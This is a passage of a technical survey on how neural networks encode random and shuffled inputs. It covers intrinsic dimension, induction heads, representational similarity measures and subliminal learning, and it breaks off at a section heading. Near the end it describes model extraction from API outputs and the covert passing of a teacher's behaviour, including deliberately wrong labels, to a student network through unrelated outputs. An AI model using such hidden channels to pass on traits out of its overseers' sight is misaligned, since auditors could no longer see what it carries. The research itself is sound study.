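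Around the peak layers, probes became worse at recovering the length of a sentence or which words it contained, while probes for swapped word order or an implausible word reached or came close to their best accuracy. This suggests that the encoding of the last token had shifted from the wording of the sentence towards its grammar and meaning, which shuffled text mostly lacks.

*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of language model encodings of artificial 17-word sentences. Each slot in a sentence had a list of 50 possible words. In one dataset, the researchers chose the words independently, which gave 12 degrees of freedom. In three others, they tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, which left 6, 4 or 3. The intrinsic dimension was higher for datasets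 with more degrees of freedom. When the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence, the dimension fell to a low range and differed much less between the four datasets.

This only partly resembles feature collapse. Lee and colleagues also measured *linear* dimension, the number of straight directions needed to capture 99% of the variation, and found that shuffling raised it. In seven of the nine models tested, linear dimension closely followed how poorly the text compressed with gzip (rank correlations of 0.86 to 1.00), while intrinsic dimension did not. The encodings of shuffled sentences therefore still spread over many directions and reflected differences in wording. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models could not combine the words into a meaning, which would leave fewer ways for the encodings to vary locally.

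### The tokens of one prompt

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, reported that shuffling raises intrinsic dimension, which looks like the opposite result. They cut a prompt of 1,024 tokens into blocks and put the blocks in random order, using smaller and smaller blocks until they were shuffling single tokens. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and the peak rose as they shuffled more. Replacing words with random ones had a similar effect, which was visible with only 10% of the words replaced and levelled off at around 40 to 60%.

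The two studies measure different clouds:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Viswanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One point is | the last token of a sequence | any token of the prompt |
| One cloud is | 10,000 separate sequences | 1,024 tokens of one prompt |
| Shuffling makes the dimension | lower | higher |

The results are consistent. Viswanathan and colleagues also measured last tokens across 2,244 prompts and found a higher peak for unshuffled text, as Cheng and colleagues did. Tokens within a coherent prompt share a subject and constrain one another, so their encodings vary in fewer independent ways. Shuffling removes those constraints. Across many sequences, shuffling removes the differences in meaning between them.

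Their explanation is less clear, because they attribute the high dimension of last tokens across prompts to the weak connection in meaning between prompts, but attribute the lower dimension of shuffled last tokens to an even weaker connection.

They also related the dimension of a prompt to the model's surprise, or average surprisal:

surprisal = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Average surprisal measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is 0.69 if the model gives every actual next token a probability of 50%, and 6.9 if it gives each a probability of 0.1%. Prompts with higher surprisal had higher intrinsic dimension in all four models tested, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 in OPT. This fits the shuffling result, since shuffled text is hard to predict.

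Viswanathan and colleagues trace the link to the last step of the model, which turns the final encoding into a score for each vocabulary entry and then into probabilities. They argue that the probabilities tend to be more spread out when the scores can vary in more independent ways. They show this exactly only for a toy case, in which the probabilities are drawn evenly from all possible distributions over D tokens. The average entropy is then 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D, or 1.9 for 10 tokens and 4.2 for 100. In Llama 3, the dimension of the scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the entropy of the predictions.

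The link doesn't hold for comparisons between models. Across combinations of model and text collection, Cheng and colleagues found that a higher peak in dimension went with lower surprisal, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.09). A high dimension can be a sign of a model that predicts poorly or of a capable one, depending on which point cloud is measured.

### How far to trust the estimates

Intrinsic dimension estimators can be badly wrong when their assumptions fail. For 200 points spaced evenly along a straight line, TwoNN gives 200/(2 ln 2) ≈ 144 instead of 1. Each interior point has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so the ratio of those distances is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Only the two end points contribute to the sum, with ln 2 each. *IdEst* (2026) found the same failure for evenly spaced points on a helix, where the estimate grew without limit as points were added.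 Encodings of text aren't evenly spaced, but Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, conclude that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of network encodings either.

The estimate also depends on which texts are sampled. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) worked with 10,000 encodings at a time and varied how many different nouns the texts ended in. Encodings of the same word tend to cluster. If the texts end in 100 nouns, each noun has 100 encodings, and a neighbourhood of 50 points usually stays inside one noun's cluster. The estimate then describes how one word's encoding varies with context. A neighbourhood of 200 has to include other nouns, so the estimate describes how different words relate to one another.

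Osman and colleagues found that having a larger number of distinct final words lowers the estimated dimension in small neighbourhoods and raises it in large ones. In Qwen3-8B, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions, but the order reversed when the researchers sampled 25 words of each type equally often.

Differences in the final word weaken the result of Lee and colleagues. Their unshuffled sentences always end in one of 50 words for jobs, while their shuffled sentences can end in several hundred different words. They used TwoNN, which uses the smallest possible neighbourhoods, so the greater variety of final words would probably have lowered the estimate for shuffled sentences even if meaning played no role. The comparison by Cheng and colleagues is safer because their real and shuffled sequences end in words drawn with the same frequencies. However, they sometimes used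 different neighbourhood sizes for the two, such as k = 32 for real and k = 128 for shuffled novels in Llama 3.

The evidence for the peak itself is stronger. Osman and colleagues found a peak in the middle layers with both small and large neighbourhoods, in tests that included the newer Qwen3-8B. They also found a second, sharper peak in late layers, but only where the estimate was switching from one kind of neighbourhood to the other, and they regard it as an artefact.

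### How a model copies random tokens

Language models can perform tasks on random tokens when the tasks don't depend on meaning. For example, if a random sequence appears twice in a prompt, models can predict the second copy from the first. Attention heads do this. For each token, an attention head scores that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted sum of information from those tokens to the current token's encoding.

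*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an *induction head* by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. When the current token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. In the text K Q Z M K, for example, the head attends from the second K to Q and makes Q more likely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how two heads in different layers produce this behaviour in a small model.

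In the first step, a *previous-token head* copies the identity of each token into the encoding of the token after it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | K | Q | Z | M | K |
| Identity copied from the token before | none | K | Q | Z | M |

In the second step, an induction head in a later layer compares the current token, K, with the copied identities in the bottom row and finds a match at position 2. The head attends to that position, reads the token there, Q, and raises the probability of Q. Once Q has been added to the text, the same two steps raise the probability of Z.

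The first step depends only on position and the second only on whether two identities match, so neither involves what K or Q means. To see how one set of weights can test for a match across the whole vocabulary, suppose each token t has a vector e_t of length 1 and the head scores a current token a against a copied identity b as

score = s · (e_a · e_b)

The score is s if the tokens are the same and close to 0 if they differ, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical dot product of about 1/√4096 = 0.016. With s = 10 and 50 positions to choose from, the matching position gets a weight of about e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 49) = 99.8%. This is an idealization, since real token vectors aren't random and related words have similar vectors. A model that instead memorized which token follows which would need an entry for each of 10 billion possible pairs, and those entries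 would be useless for a sequence with no regular pattern.

The rule works for any arrangement of tokens, but each token must have a distinct, well-learned vector, so Feucht and colleagues avoid tokens that were rare in training. Random images are different because an autoencoder has to fit the whole image into a short encoding, while a transformer keeps an encoding for every token, and a later attention head can look up any of them.

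### Induction heads in current models

Repeated random tokens are the standard test for induction heads because they avoid confounds from normal token statistics (*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, 2024). *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* gave Llama-3-8B 50 random tokens repeated four times and found that about 3% of heads scored at least 0.3, with some as high as 0.98, where an ideal induction head scores 1.

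The scores aren't always comparable between studies. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports averages of 0.31 and 0.34 for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B. These averages can hardly be on the same scale as a measure on which only 3% of heads reach 0.3.

Random text can also reveal heads that are hard to notice on ordinary text. In Gemma-2-2B, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that the strongest induction head scored 0.94 on random text. On typical web text, the same head was almost inactive, ranking 203rd of 208 heads on a measure of activity.

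### Identity and meaning take separate routes

Feucht and colleagues tested whether copying tokens and copying meanings depend on the same attention heads. They first found the heads that most raised the probability of the next token in a repeated random sequence, which they called token induction heads. They then looked for heads that raised the probability of a later part of a word, such as "ax" in "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that does this is probably carrying the whole word, so they called these concept induction heads. The two groups overlapped little.

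Next, they switched off the strongest heads of each kind by replacing each head's output with its average output on other text. The models had to continue a list of ten items, either by copying the items or by giving their translations, synonyms or antonyms. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
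| Copy English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Unaffected | Gets worse |

A model can copy English words by identity or by meaning, so it can still copy them after losing one of these abilities. Random tokens have no meaning, so the model can only copy them by identity. When 32 of its token induction heads, which copy by identity, were removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, keeping the gist but dropping the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token induction heads was less clear in Pythia.

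The concept induction heads carry something close to a word's meaning without its form. The researchers recorded these heads' output while Llama-2-7B translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child".

A model's encodings of a random sequence can be used to reproduce it because they record which token was in each position, but the sequence has no meaning for the concept heads to extract. The low intrinsic dimension of the encodings of shuffled text is not evidence that the model has lost track of the tokens.

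### Random text can be easier to copy than regular text

Copying by matching works best when every stretch of text is unique, so random text is ideal for it. A string of 1,000 random letters has about 500,000 pairs of positions, but there are 26⁵ ≈ 11.9 million possible five-letter stretches. The chance that any five-letter stretch occurs twice is therefore about 4%, and the last five letters almost always identify a single place to continue from. In a string of 1,000 identical letters, the last five match at almost every position, so they don't identify a single place.

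*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on long runs of the same letter, either stopping early or continuing far too long. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings made by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000 and then flipping some symbols at random. All three models copied the strings less accurately when more of the repetition remained.

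Wen and colleagues conjecture that the models search for a similar stretch of text, much as induction heads do, instead of counting positions. Guo and colleagues prove a related limit for transformers that compute with limited precision and get position information only from an adjustment to their attention scores that stops changing beyond some distance. After a long enough run of identical tokens, one more no longer changes such a model's prediction, so the model can't determine when to stop. The proof doesn't cover rotary position encoding, which most leading models use, but in their experiments small models with that encoding also failed on long runs, even at lengths within the training range.

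## Whether separately trained models agree on random inputs

Many language models copy random tokens with the same kind of attention head, but that shows agreement only on one narrow task. Separately trained models could also agree more generally about which inputs are similar to each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they increasingly do. Under this hypothesis, networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences similarly give partial information about the same world, so a model that improves on either has to capture more of that world.

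Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a benchmark of varied visual tasks encoded the photographs more similarly to one another than weak models did. They also gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely the similarities among its caption encodings matched those among the vision models' picture encodings.

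Random inputs are a natural control for this hypothesis because an image of random pixels shows nothing in the world. If two models agree on noise as much as on photographs, their agreement must have some other source, such as a common architecture or the way the score works. If they agree less on noise, the result is consistent with the hypothesis but may also fit other explanations.

### Two measures of agreement

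To compare two models' patterns of similarity, Huh and colleagues mainly used the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each of n inputs, one lists its k nearest neighbours in model A and its k nearest neighbours in model B, and counts how many inputs are on both lists:

overlap = (1/(n·k)) · Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

The result is 1 if the lists always match and 0 if they never share an input.

The other common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Gondhalekar and colleagues used to compare the layers of a single network. It takes account of all the similarities and their sizes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, put model A's encodings in the rows of a matrix X and model B's in the rows of Y, and subtract each column's average. Then

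CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating an encoding or multiplying it by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it along one direction does not. Kornblith and colleagues wanted that sensitivity. They proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change gives the same score to all encodings with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs, so it can't tell them apart.

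The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose three models encode six inputs as one number each:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| Model B | 10 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Model C | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 26 |

When each encoding is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation. Models A and B group the inputs into the same pairs, so their overlap for k = 1 is 1, but B puts the pairs in a different order, so their CKA is 0.28. Model C places every input within 2 of its position in A, so the CKA of A and C is 0.99. These small shifts still change the nearest neighbour of four of the six inputs, so their overlap is 0.33.

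### How width and depth raise the scores

Two unrelated sets of encodings can have a high CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score expected by chance grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. For encodings made of independent random numbers, it is about d/(n + d). For example, if the pixels are treated as encodings, two unrelated sets of 100 noise images with 784 pixels each have a CKA of about 784/884 = 0.89. This happens because noise images are almost equally far apart, and any two sets of equidistant points have the same table of similarities, however the points are paired.

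Larger models usually have wider encodings, which raise the chance level, so the models can seem to converge even when they haven't. In the comparison by Huh and colleagues, the ratio of encoding width to number of inputs (d/n) ranged from 0.19 to 8, which for independent random numbers would mean chance scores from 0.16 to 0.89. Trained encodings vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance scores would be lower. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

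Depth also raises scores because researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768 pairs. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected gain from picking the best of M pairs is at most proportional to √(ln M), under mild conditions on how the scores vary. Going from two models with 2 layers each to two with 128 multiplies that limit by √7 ≈ 2.6. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, so the real gain is smaller.

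A permutation baseline estimates the chance level for the particular models and procedure:

1. Compute the score to be reported, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its encoding of a dog is paired with the other model's encoding of a bridge. Apply the same shuffle to every layer and compute the score again, including the search.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 200, and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
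4. Replace the original score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ.

Calibration turns a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 into 0.17 and leaves a perfect score at 1. Shuffling keeps each model's width, depth and spread of encodings and removes only the correspondence between inputs. In the example with 100 noise images, the shuffled scores would also be about 0.89, so the calibrated score would be near 0.

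### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 204 pairs of models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

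Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the negative half of that conclusion and regard convergence on overall distances as an open question. They show that when the score is a maximum over layers, the calibration can itself remove the trend, because the chance level of that maximum grows with the number of directions the encodings effectively use. For one family of language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend in CKA kept its sign.

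In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), vision and language models agreed on close neighbours and also on minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. Agreement weakened when distances had to match more closely. Shi and colleagues point out that every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so the tree test mostly repeats the neighbour test.

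The agreement between vision and language models is also small in absolute terms. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared all layers of the vision model DINOv3 with all layers of the language model Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia pictures and captions. The best-matched layers, 21 and 30, had an overlap of 0.143, meaning they shared about 1.4 of each input's 10 nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Two vision models reached an overlap of 0.538, and two language models about 0.5.

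The overlap between vision and language appeared mainly in later layers, but always peaked before the final ones. About 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions captured most of it. On pictures with detailed captions written by people, the overlap exceeded 0.3 and rose with the language model's score on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.66). On short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation was 0.46. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the overlap but left the correlation at 0.59, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Herbst and colleagues suggest that the shared structure appears when the text clearly describes the picture. With random pixels and random words, the text would describe nothing in the picture.

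### Networks agree before training

Agreement that comes from the inputs themselves remains after calibration. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to get similar encodings in almost any network, because even random weights roughly preserve distances. Shuffling breaks this correspondence, so it counts as real agreement under the permutation baseline.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed this effect in image classifiers. They made two scrambled copies of a trained network by adding large random numbers to all its weights. In the first layer, the two copies had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 photographs, while the original network and a version trained further on a similar task scored only 0.95. Cui and colleagues then used linear regression to remove the part of each network's similarity table that pixel similarity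 predicts. The scores fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair now scored higher, as one would expect.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested several such baselines on a larger scale. The researchers gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of objects and broke each model's table of similarities between the photographs into 50 components, such as one that is high for pictures of food. Each component has a universality score, calibrated against shuffled images, that measures how consistently it reappears in the other models.

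| Source of the encodings | Compared with | Mean universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Other trained networks | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 |
| Pixels alone, without a network | Trained networks | 0.031 |
| Simulated Gaussian noise | Trained networks | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Mahner and colleagues simulated noise by drawing random numbers and using them in place of encodings, so 0.030 is the lowest score one can expect from the procedure. It isn't zero because about 5% of chance matches pass the threshold. The simulated noise was never fed to a network, so the table doesn't show whether networks agree on noise images.

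It does show that trained networks share something that comes from neither the pixels nor random weights. Untrained networks agreed with one another slightly more than trained networks did, but had almost nothing in common with the trained ones. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), the encodings of randomly initialized language models were likewise more similar to one another than those of trained models. High agreement between two models is therefore evidence that they have learned the same things only if it is higher than the agreement between untrained versions of the same models, or different in kind.

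Mahner and colleagues also found no reliable link between a vision model's universality and its accuracy or size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scale drives convergence. Their scores were highest in early layers (0.377) and fell towards the end of the network, although they scored each depth against a different reference set. Agreement between vision and language models instead rises towards the end. A likely reason for the difference is that early layers of vision models stay close to the pixels, an input that vision models share with each other but not with language models.

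### A test on random images

The most direct test with random images is informal and comes from a forum post. Its author repeated the alignment analysis for a range of image classifiers on ImageNet, ImageNet-O (photographs chosen to be out-of-distribution for ImageNet classifiers) and randomly generated images. The correlations between alignment scores were strong on both sets of photographs and much lower on the random images. The author took this as evidence that the models capture a universal structure, and that neither overlapping training data nor model capacity explains the agreement.

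The correlation was between alignment scores, which summarize comparisons between models, and not between the encodings themselves. A low correlation between these scores doesn't imply low alignment. If the overlap on noise is at chance for every pair of models, with 10 neighbours for each of 1,024 images, each pair shares about 100 neighbours out of 10,240, give or take 10. The differences between pairs are then sampling error and won't correlate with anything. The correlation could be just as low if every pair scored 0.9.

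The post's text doesn't state which alignment measure the author used, what each set of scores was correlated with, how many models and images were used, or how the random images were made. It shows results in plots without stating the numbers, and it reports no permutation baseline or results for untrained networks. The code is in a linked notebook.

Agreement on ImageNet-O does not rule out shared training data as the cause, because the models still learned from the same photographs. Testing that explanation requires varying the training data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, training pairs of models on data sets with controlled amounts of overlap. They measured CKA on familiar data and on out-of-distribution data, such as digits for classifiers trained on photographs. In nearly all cases, models were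 more similar when their training data or their tasks overlapped more. Overlapping data therefore probably contributes to the agreement on ImageNet-O.

The weak result on random images is also what one would expect if the models treated noise and photographs in exactly the same way. Suppose two models each reproduce the distances between images with an independent random error of 2%. If the distances between photographs vary by 20%, the correlation between the two models' distances is

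0.20² / (0.20² + 0.02²) = 0.99

The distances between uniform noise images of 784 pixels vary by only about 2%, so for them the correlation is

0.02² / (0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.50

The models are equally accurate in both cases, but noise has almost no neighbourhood structure for them to agree on. The overlap of nearest neighbours falls even more, because it depends on the order of the few smallest distances. An alignment score on independent noise images therefore reflects both how differently the models encode noise and how little structure the noise has.

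The result is compatible with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. It does count against one simple alternative, that flexible models score high on any input. A better test would check whether the models encode slightly altered copies of the same noise image similarly. Untrained networks would probably pass that test too, so a trained model's success would be less informative than its failure, which would indicate feature collapse.

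### Agreement about one input at a time

Another way round the lack of structure in noise is to compare each unfamiliar input with a fixed set of ordinary ones. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, developed a measure that allows this. Each row of a model's similarity table lists how similar one input is to all the others. Their score for input i is the cosine of the angle between its rows in the two models:

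score(i) = cos(K_A(i), K_B(i))

The score for an input is 1 if both models place it in the same relations to the other inputs, even if the models match badly on those other inputs. An average over inputs, such as CKA, would hide this difference between inputs.

Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs that differed only in their random starting weights. Earlier work had found a CKA above 0.9 for such pairs in the layer before the output. Most of the 10,000 test images scored highly, but on average 710 scored below 0.85. The two networks predicted different classes most often for these low-scoring images, and misclassified most of them. Disagreement between models may therefore be a warning that an input is badly encoded.

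They then altered 10% of the test images to no longer resemble the training data. For several kinds of alteration, the altered images scored lower than the originals. A lack of neighbourhood structure could explain low scores in the test on random images, but not here, because most of the comparison images were ordinary photographs.

The experiment is limited as evidence about noise because the altered images still contained a picture, and none consisted of independent random pixels. One kind of alteration was adversarial, computed against one of the two networks, which would push that network's encoding away from the other's. All the networks had the same design and training set, so the result shows how far the starting weights alone can change the encoding of an unfamiliar input.

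### Rare words and random tokens

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why agreement should weaken as inputs become less familiar. They model an encoding as

f(X) = A · (Z(X) ⊙ M) + η

Z(X) is a long list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes the input X has, such as "animal" or "plural". It depends only on the input, so it is the same for every model, and Bangachev and colleagues call it the signal. M is a list of strengths, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A contains one direction in the encoding for each attribute. M and A differ between models because of their architecture and training, and this variation is the bias. The last term, η, is noise, the error left from learning about X from limited data.

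Suppose two words have three attributes each, all with strength 1/√3, and share two of them. The shared attributes contribute 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 to the similarity of the words' encodings in any network that gives them those strengths. The other contributions, from overlap between the directions in A and from η, vary between networks. If they are small, two networks will agree on which words are close neighbours, even though differences in strength change the exact distances. The model therefore predicts the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found.

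Bangachev and colleagues argue that wider models agree more partly because their encodings are better, and not only because the chance level is higher. They measured a decrease in interference between attribute directions in 30 models. More dimensions leave room for these directions to be closer to perpendicular, so they interfere less with one another.

One test of the noise term compared language models with text-embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector for search) on common English words. For every pair of models, the overlap of nearest neighbours was higher for more frequent words, and it fell roughly linearly with 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. The error of an average shrinks in the same way, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have about 10 times the error.

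None of the learned attributes would apply to an image of random pixels, so only the model-specific terms would remain. Bangachev and colleagues write that one can "hardly expect any non-trivial alignment" far out of distribution, but they did not measure this. The frequency result can't be extended to inputs that never occur, because 1/√f is undefined at f = 0. Real networks also respond to noise with whichever learned features it triggers, and two networks may have learned some of the same features.

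Random text is an intermediate case because only the arrangement of the tokens is new. If the trend for single words carries over to sequences, models should agree more about shuffled text than about uniformly random tokens, most of which are rare. Two language models given the same uniformly random tokens could then disagree partly because neither has learned those tokens well, regardless of how they handle the lack of order.

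## What a network's responses to noise reveal about its weights

A network's response to a noise image can depend more on its weights than on the image, as with the autoencoders' invented characters. A digit classifier's responses to thousands of noise images can contain enough information to teach another network to recognize digits.

### Recovering a linear map from random inputs

A linear map computes the output w · x, where x is the input and w is a list of weights. In distillation, a *student* map learns to give the same outputs as a *teacher* map with fixed weights w\*. Each input adds one equation for the student's weights, w · x = w\* · x. A single output reveals little about its image or the weights. With images of 784 pixels, the student has 784 unknown weights. Any 784 images of Gaussian noise are linearly independent with probability 1, so their outputs together determine every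 weight, and the only solution is w = w\*.

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved that gradient descent finds this solution when the teacher's output is a probability and the student starts with all weights at zero. If there are fewer inputs than weights, the student ends at the projection of w\* onto the subspace that the inputs span. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives the result for any starting weights w₀:

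ŵ = w₀ + P(w\* − w₀)

Here P projects onto the subspace spanned by the training inputs. The student closes the part of the gap that lies in this subspace and keeps its starting weights in every other direction.

For example, suppose a linear student with three inputs starts with weights (1, 1, 1) and is trained to match a teacher with weights (2, −1, 3). On Gaussian inputs, the student ends with weights (2, −1, 3). If the third input is always 0 in training, like a black margin pixel in MNIST, it ends with (2, −1, 1). It then matches the teacher whenever the third input is 0, but its output for (0, 0, 1) is off by 2.

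If the teacher also started at (1, 1, 1) and learned from data whose third input is always 0, its third weight is still 1. A student with the same start can then recover all of the teacher's weights from equally limited data, because it has to learn only what the teacher's training changed.

The outputs of a non-linear network never determine every weight, since reordering its hidden units leaves the outputs unchanged. The outputs can still be enough to copy much of what the network does. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) found in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* that text models trained only on another model's answers to random word sequences did well on real text, though worse than the original. Separately trained models often disagreed about these sequences, which suggests that the answers depend on the particular model.

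### A digit classifier trained on noise

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case where the student learns from outputs that seem unrelated to the ability it acquires. They called the effect *subliminal learning*. In the image version, the networks have 13 outputs: ten for the digit classes and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The experiment has four steps:

1. The teacher and the student start with the same random weights.
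2. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits. Its loss includes only the ten class outputs, but the auxiliary outputs change too, because they depend on the same hidden layers.
3. The student learns to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random pixels. Its training includes no digits, labels or class outputs.
4. The researchers test the student's ten class outputs on real digits.

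According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the student classified over 50% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. A student that starts from different random weights stays near chance, so the effect depends on the shared starting weights.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. The students' accuracy averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26% to 76%. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 units, with 270,093 weights and biases in total. The student was trained to match the teacher's softmax probabilities for the three auxiliary outputs, which amount to two independent numbers per image, or 120,000 for the 60,000 noise images. That is too few to determine all the weights,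 so the student can't be reconstructing the teacher from scratch.

The student learns its own teacher's behaviour, including the mistakes. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained teachers on deliberately wrong labels, such as every digit's label shifted by one. The students reproduced the wrong labelling more often than chance, though they had never seen it.

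### Why matching auxiliary outputs teaches digits

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain the transfer in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* by following one training step of each network. Let g(x) be the encoding at the last hidden layer. The class outputs are C · g(x) and the auxiliary outputs are A · g(x), where C and A are matrices of output weights. Let G(x) be the matrix of derivatives of g(x) with respect to the hidden weights. The two networks start with the same weights, so C, A and G are the same for both.

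1. The teacher takes a step on a digit image x. The loss pushes its class outputs in a direction r, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, minus the current class probabilities. The hidden weights change by a · G(x)ᵀCᵀr, where a is the step size.
2. This also changes the teacher's auxiliary outputs on a noise image u, by a · Mᵀr, where M = C · G(x) · G(u)ᵀ · Aᵀ.
3. The student still has the starting weights, so its auxiliary outputs on u differ from the teacher's by exactly this change. To reduce the difference, it takes a step of size b, which changes its hidden weights by b · G(u)ᵀAᵀ · (a · Mᵀr).
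4. The student's class outputs on the digit image therefore change by ab · MMᵀr.

M is the *cross-task kernel*, a table with one row for each class and one column for each auxiliary output. Each entry measures how much a step that raises one auxiliary output on the noise image also raises one class output on the digit image.

The matrix MMᵀ is *positive semi-definite*, meaning that r · (MMᵀr) is at least zero for any r, because it equals the squared length ‖Mᵀr‖². The student's class outputs therefore either move towards the correct answer or don't move in that direction.

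The arbitrary link between noise and digits does no harm because it enters the calculation twice, so its sign cancels. Suppose there are two classes and one auxiliary output, with M = (0.3, −0.2). If the first class is correct and both have a probability of 50%, then r = (0.5, −0.5), and the teacher's auxiliary output rises by 0.25, ignoring step sizes. When the student raises its auxiliary output to match, its class outputs change by 0.25 × (0.3, −0.2) = (0.075, −0.05), which favours the correct class. If M were (−0.3, 0.2) instead, the auxiliary output would fall by 0.25, and the student's class outputs would still change by (0.075, −0.05).

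The cancellation fails if the two networks have different starting weights. With M = (−0.3, 0.2) for the teacher and (0.3, −0.2) for the student, the student's class outputs change by (−0.075, 0.05), away from the correct class. The two networks' auxiliary outputs would also differ mainly because of their starting weights, which have nothing to do with digits.

Li and colleagues checked which weights matter in networks with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs. The teacher reached 96.4% accuracy.

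| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher, all weights trainable | 75.2% |
| Same start, only the hidden weights trainable | 73.1% |
| Same start, only the auxiliary output weights trainable | 8.4% |
| Same start, no training | 8.4% |
| Different start, all weights trainable | 9.5% |

Nearly all of the transfer goes through the hidden layer, as the derivation requires.

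### How many auxiliary outputs, and which noise

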